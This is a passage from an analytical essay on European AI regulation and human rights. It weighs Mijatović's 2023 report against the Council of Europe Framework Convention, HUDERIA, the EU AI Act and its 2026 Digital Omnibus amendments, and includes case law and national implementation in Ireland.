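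In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set a stronger precedent in a separate case that Uber did contest. The court found that Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts through automated decisions in which people played little more than a symbolic part.

The Finnish credit decision dates from 21 March 2018, not 2017. A man had applied online in July 2015 for credit to buy building materials, and the lender's software refused him. It scored applicants by sex, age, first language and place of residence, and did not use his own income or payment record. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found multiple discrimination and prohibited the practice. Mijatović says that it imposed "a substantial fine", but the lender would have to pay the €100,000 only if it continued the practice.

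The Clearview case was still unresolved when she wrote about it. In May 2022, the UK data protection authority had fined the American company £7.5 million for building a facial recognition database from online photographs and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. In October 2023, a tribunal overturned both decisions because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies, which it considered outside the scope of UK data protection law. In October 2025, more than three years after the fine, a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back for a first ruling on the merits.

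Mijatović says that a first decision took several years in the cases she cites. That is roughly true of the Finnish case, but Bridges got his first ruling about a year after he filed his claim. The Clearview case suggests that appeals can take longer than the first decision.

### Making it easier to bring a claim

People who suspect discrimination usually have little evidence, because the other side holds the data. EU equality law therefore divides the burden of proof. The claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The other side must then prove that there was none.

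In the housing example, a family might show that applicants from its ethnic group wait a year longer than others with the same needs. The city would then have to prove that the software did not discriminate, or that there was a good reason for the difference. If the city could not explain the scores, it would probably lose. The Court of Justice applied this reasoning in a 1989 case against the Danish employer Danfoss. It held that if women earned less on average under a pay system that nobody could understand, the employer had to prove that the system was fair.

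Mijatović recommends that new AI laws include this shift. One participant in her exchange with NHRSs went further, arguing that the user of an algorithm should bear the burden of proof whenever someone alleges discrimination. That would help people who cannot obtain any statistics, but it would also make organisations defend themselves against unfounded claims. A court could instead shift the burden when an organisation refuses to release the relevant figures. Neither rule would help much with other rights, such as privacy, where people often struggle to find out what happened at all.

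She also asks states to consider collective redress, which allows many people to seek a remedy in one case. This suits AI because a single system can affect thousands of people, each of whom may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Groups can win cases about such systems, as the Bologna unions and the organisations that challenged SyRI did. Compensation is harder to win collectively, because losses may differ from person to person. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users, partly because the claimant had not tried to prove what each of them had suffered. Critics of collective claims worry that lawyers and investors will take much of the money.

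Mijatović concludes from "the few cases that have been brought" that people significantly underreport the harm AI does to human rights. The number of cases cannot prove this, since a low number could also mean that serious harm is rare, or that people use ordinary appeals without mentioning an algorithm. The facts of the cases are better evidence of underreporting. The SyRI law did not require the state to tell people about risk reports, so many of them had no reason to complain, and the childcare benefits scandal continued for years before the government admitted the scale of the harm. For a reliable estimate, researchers would need to compare the number of complaints with the results of independent tests of the systems.

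## Do the later treaty and the EU AI Act meet the report's demands?

The texts of both laws meet several of Mijatović's demands, but people cannot yet rely on most of the new protection. The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024, but the treaty is not yet in force. The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or later.

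| Demand in the 2023 report | Framework Convention | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for public bodies and companies in every sector | Covers public bodies; each state chooses how to deal with companies; excludes defence | Covers both, but most duties concern listed high-risk uses; excludes defence and national security |
| Mandatory, published impact assessments | Requires risk management throughout a system's life, but not publication | Requires assessments from public bodies and some companies; the public sees a summary at most |
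| Independent supervision | Requires independent oversight, in a form each state chooses | Requires independent national authorities; the European Commission supervises some systems itself |
| Access to information | Gives documentation to bodies that each state authorises | Gives regulators access to data and sometimes source code; rights bodies apply to the regulators |
| Remedies | Requires effective remedies and a way to complain | Gives rights to complain and to an explanation, but not to compensation |

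### The Framework Convention

*Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Marcu, 2024) describes the treaty as the first binding one of its kind. Countries outside Europe can join it, and eleven non-member states, including the United States and Japan, took part in the negotiations as observers.

By October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatures, from 15 Council of Europe member states, five other countries and the EU, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Article 30 of the treaty requires five ratifications, at least three of them by member states, followed by a wait of at least three months. The EU is not a member state, so three member states and one other signatory still have to ratify. Because of the waiting period, the treaty cannot enter into force before 2027.

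Under Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), states must apply all its obligations to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU has declared that it will rely on the AI Act. The same company could therefore have different duties in two countries bound by the treaty. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the setting in which states negotiated the treaty affected how it covers public authorities and private actors.

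The treaty excludes national defence. States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international human rights law. So the European Convention on Human Rights still applies to a security service's surveillance software, but the service may not have to meet the treaty's additional duties. The treaty also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. This exemption fits poorly with Mijatović's view that harm can begin when developers collect their data.

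Three articles matter most for her other demands:

- Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies, to the extent that a state's international obligations already require them. People must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision.
- Article 16 requires states to have measures for identifying and reducing risks to human rights, and to see that these continue throughout a system's life. It does not require public bodies to publish the results.
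- Article 26 requires one or more oversight mechanisms that work independently and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. In 2023 Mijatović had still been unsure whether the treaty would contain such a duty.

Mijatović was still Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights when the negotiations reached their final stage, and she asked for "unambiguous obligations". She wanted a duty to protect people from violations by both public and private actors, and any exemption to be necessary and proportionate. She also asked for clear criteria for banning unacceptable uses of AI and for a right to have a person review automated decisions.

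The final treaty falls short of this. Each state decides for itself whether any uses need a ban, and the remedies article does not name human review as a right. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) says that states can fulfil many obligations through existing laws or administrative measures such as guidance and circulars, and that the treaty is not intended to create new human rights. A government with good equality and data protection laws might therefore change little after ratifying. The treaty could make more difference in a country that has no independent oversight of AI.

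### HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method

HUDERIA is a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which had negotiated the treaty, adopted it in November 2024. It has four parts:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The team looks at what the system is for, how its developers built it and where people will use it. This also helps the team decide whether the system needs a full assessment.
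2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team identifies the people whom the system may affect and asks for their views.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** For each possible harm, the team considers how serious it would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The team tries to avoid each harm altogether. If it cannot, it plans how to reduce the harm, restore people's situation or compensate them.

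The team repeats the work as the system or its surroundings change. For the city's housing software, the first part should lead the team to question the use of past addresses. In the third part, the team might rate two extra years in a damp flat as a serious harm that no later decision could fully reverse.

The content of a HUDERIA assessment comes close to what Mijatović wanted, because it covers all human rights and the whole life of a system. Its early check is similar to the one Blijden and colleagues recommended after studying the Dutch assessments. However, HUDERIA is guidance, and states can meet their treaty obligations with a different method. It does not make assessments mandatory or public.

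### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to companies and public bodies, and it bans a few practices. Most of its other duties concern systems on a high-risk list, which covers uses in areas such as recruitment, education, policing, migration and public benefits. Mijatović wanted legal frameworks for all AI systems that could interfere with human rights, whatever the sector. Her example, software that moderates posts on platforms, is not on the list, although the EU's Digital Services Act regulates platforms.

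The city's housing software would probably be high-risk, because it would help decide who receives an essential public service. The city would then have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, a copy of the provision, this duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. It also applies to banks that check people's creditworthiness and companies that price life or health insurance. Most other private employers do not have to carry out the assessment, even if they use high-risk software to choose staff.

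The city would have to describe who could be affected and how, what human oversight it has arranged, and what it would do if something went wrong. It would have to update the assessment if these facts changed, which partly meets Mijatović's demand for checks after deployment. It would send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

The public would see less than Mijatović wanted. She had asked states to extend impact assessments to policing and migration and to publish the results. Under the Act, a public body must register its use of a high-risk system in an EU database and include a summary of the assessment, but police, migration and border authorities register in a section that is closed to the public, which is a significant gap. The Act also sets no maximum fine for breaches of Article 27, so the penalty for skipping an assessment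 depends largely on national rules.

Regulators have better access to information than anyone else. They can examine training data, and they can demand source code if other ways of checking a system have failed. This largely meets Mijatović's demand for regulators.

The remedies are weaker. Anyone who suspects an infringement can complain, but the authority only has to take complaints into account in its supervision and does not have to give the complainant a decision on compensation (SpringLex's copy of *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, 2024). A person whom a decision seriously affects can also ask for an explanation, which must cover the part that AI played and the main elements of the decision (SpringLex's copy of *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). That would help the family in the housing example to appeal,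 but they would still have to go to court under other laws to get the decision overturned.

The Act also does not make the shift in the burden of proof that Mijatović had asked for. The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2022 that would have made some legal claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. New EU product liability rules cover software in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They help people who suffer injury or property damage, but not those who suffer only discrimination.

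### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its biggest change was to the dates on which the high-risk duties apply:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
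| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is longer for many existing systems. If a company puts its housing software on the market before December 2027 and does not significantly change the design, a city that uses it has until August 2030 to comply. Data protection and equality law apply in the meantime, but the city does not yet need the assessment that Mijatović wanted.

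It is unclear when people can start using the right to an explanation. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), written before the Omnibus amendment, told consumers that they would have this right from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not change that date, but the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A company could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until then.

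Other changes also reduce what the public can learn. A company that decides its system is not high-risk, even though the system's use is on the list, must still register it but no longer has to publish a short summary of its reasons. Public bodies can reuse parts of their data protection assessments in the fundamental rights assessment. This will save work, but it may encourage the narrow focus on data protection that Mijatović criticised.

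A few changes help her aims. Users of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias and strict safeguards are in place. The city could use such data to check whether its software put one ethnic group lower on the list. From 2 December 2026, the EU also bans AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children.

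### Rights bodies and Ireland's bill

Mijatović wanted national human rights structures to have access to information. Article 77 of the AI Act gives a version of this access to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights under EU law. Before the Omnibus, these bodies could request documents on listed high-risk systems. They now apply to the market surveillance authority, which must pass on any information or documents they need, and obtain them from the company if necessary. This makes the power less direct, but it is also broader because the wording is no longer limited to high-risk systems. Rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to approach a company themselves.

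The Omnibus also gives the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain systems, including AI built into very large online platforms and many systems developed by the same company as the general-purpose model they run on. The office may have more expertise than a small national regulator. But the Commission is also trying to promote Europe's AI industry, and Mijatović asked for fully independent authorities.

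Ireland shows how much depends on national law. The government's outline of a Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill would create an AI Office of Ireland to coordinate enforcement of the AI Act. Nine Irish bodies, including the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), have powers under Article 77 of the Act. In May 2026 IHREC told a parliamentary committee that the new office would be under ministerial control and that the plan lacked resources and transparency (*Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation*, 2026). It also asked for a mandatory register of the AI systems that public bodies use.

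IHREC has an interest in getting more money and power, but its objection to ministerial control does not depend on that. An office that answers to a minister would find it hard to suspend a system that the minister's own department relies on. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently, so Ireland may have to change the plan to comply with EU law as well as to follow Mijatović's advice.

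### O'Flaherty's assessment

Michael O'Flaherty, who succeeded Mijatović in April 2024, gave his view of progress at a conference in London in December 2025. In *Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (O'Flaherty, 2025), he named seven things that good oversight needs: the right scope, attention to every kind of risk, testing throughout a system's life, strong regulators, remedies, human control and transparency.

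He thought regulation had more or less achieved a broad definition of AI, but was "not so good" at covering both the public and private sectors and "bad" at covering security and military uses. In his view, governments and companies both found lifecycle testing difficult, and he recommended HUDERIA, which he said "deserves to be better known". He considered regulators uneven across Europe and progress on remedies "patchy", partly because people did not know they could seek them.

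He also praised Ireland, the Netherlands and Denmark as the only three Council of Europe countries that had built their national human rights institutions into AI oversight. He did not explain how he had counted them. All EU states must name bodies under Article 77, so he presumably meant a larger role than that. Five months later, one of the three institutions complained about its powers and resources, which suggests that even the leading countries need to do more.

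O'Flaherty had sounded more confident after a consultation with experts in May 2025. In the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *The human line* (2025), he called the treaty and the AI Act a "robust" framework and said the immediate challenge was to implement it. Better implementation would help with weak regulators and little-known remedies, but not with military uses, which both laws exclude.

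In November 2025 he held a second consultation, with eight experts from civil society organisations. The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *Governing generative AI* (2026), a report of that meeting, warns that the proposed Digital Omnibus could weaken human rights protection and says that rights bodies were getting new tasks without more resources. According to its disclaimer, these are the participants' views and not necessarily the Commissioner's.

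The report criticises an early version of the Omnibus, and lawmakers later changed one of the provisions it mentions. The proposal would have replaced organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage this. The final law keeps a duty on organisations, but they only have to support their staff's learning, not guarantee a particular level of understanding.

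### Does regulation hold Europe back?

Mijatović called it a "misconception" that AI is too "inscrutable" to control without harming economic growth. O'Flaherty went further and spoke of a "persistent myth" that the industry spreads.

Governments can regulate the use of AI although even the developers of large models cannot fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. A regulator can test whether housing software treats similar families differently, require the city to keep records and insist that a caseworker makes the decision, without knowing how every part of the model works. If nobody can explain a system well enough to justify a decision about someone's home, the city can use a simpler one. O'Flaherty's claim that regulators can get enough access to algorithms is therefore convincing for many public services, but less so for general-purpose models with many uses.

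The EU's lawmakers gave different reasons for the Omnibus. They said that the technical standards companies needed were late, that many countries had not set up their authorities in time, and that complying was more burdensome than expected, especially for smaller companies. In their view, applying the high-risk rules on the original date would have raised costs without good reason. They also said the changes would not reduce the protection of fundamental rights.

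O'Flaherty answered the broader claim that regulation stifles innovation. He pointed out that China regulates AI heavily and is still very creative. He also cited Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, who attributes Europe's lag behind the United States to other causes, including fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and immigration policies that keep out skilled workers. He argued that people trust AI more when it is well regulated, and mentioned research by the Ada Lovelace Institute that found strong public demand for such regulation in the UK.

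Bradford's argument is a good reason not to blame regulation for everything, but it does not show that a particular rule does no harm. The Chinese example is even weaker, because China's AI rules serve different aims, including political control of content, and its companies might have done even better with fewer rules.

The lawmakers' case for a delay is stronger than the general complaint about regulation, because a small company can waste a lot of money preparing for a requirement whose technical details do not yet exist. However, governments were responsible for setting up the missing authorities, and the people affected by high-risk systems will bear the consequences of the governments' lateness. The claim that protection has not been reduced is also hard to accept for the 16 months in which listed systems can operate without the new safeguards. O'Flaherty, again speaking as Council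 of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, put his position more precisely in March 2026, saying, "Simplification must not mean the removal of safeguards". By that standard, a short delay is easier to defend than the loss of the published reasons for treating a system as low-risk.

### Did the report influence either law?

The treaty and the AI Act agree with the 2023 report on many points, but much of what they share with it predates it. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, with a list of high-risk uses, national regulators and a public database. Committees of the European Parliament voted to add a fundamental rights impact assessment on 11 May 2023, two days after Mijatović's report came out, which was far too soon for the report to have prompted the vote. A draft of the treaty was already public, and the Council of Europe had outlined HUDERIA in 2022.

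The clearest sign that Mijatović's report may have influenced the treaty is in the treaty's explanatory report. One paragraph lists where AI may affect human rights, in almost the same words and order as the introduction to her report. Both include "decisions on the creditworthiness of potential clients" and "staff recruitment and retention processes", and both go on to discuss social justice and trust between citizens and government. The drafters may have borrowed from her, or both texts may have used an earlier source. The explanatory report does not mention her report, and it lists none of her work among the documents that negotiators took into account. Either way, the passage is commentary and places no duty on any state.

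Other organisations circulated the report, including the International Ombudsman Institute, whose *The Commissioner for Human Rights publishes report “Human rights by design* (2023) brought it to the attention of ombudsman institutions. This does not show that the report changed law or practice. O'Flaherty's London speech has a lot in common with the report, including a comparison with traffic rules, but neither the speech nor the account of his November consultation mentions it.
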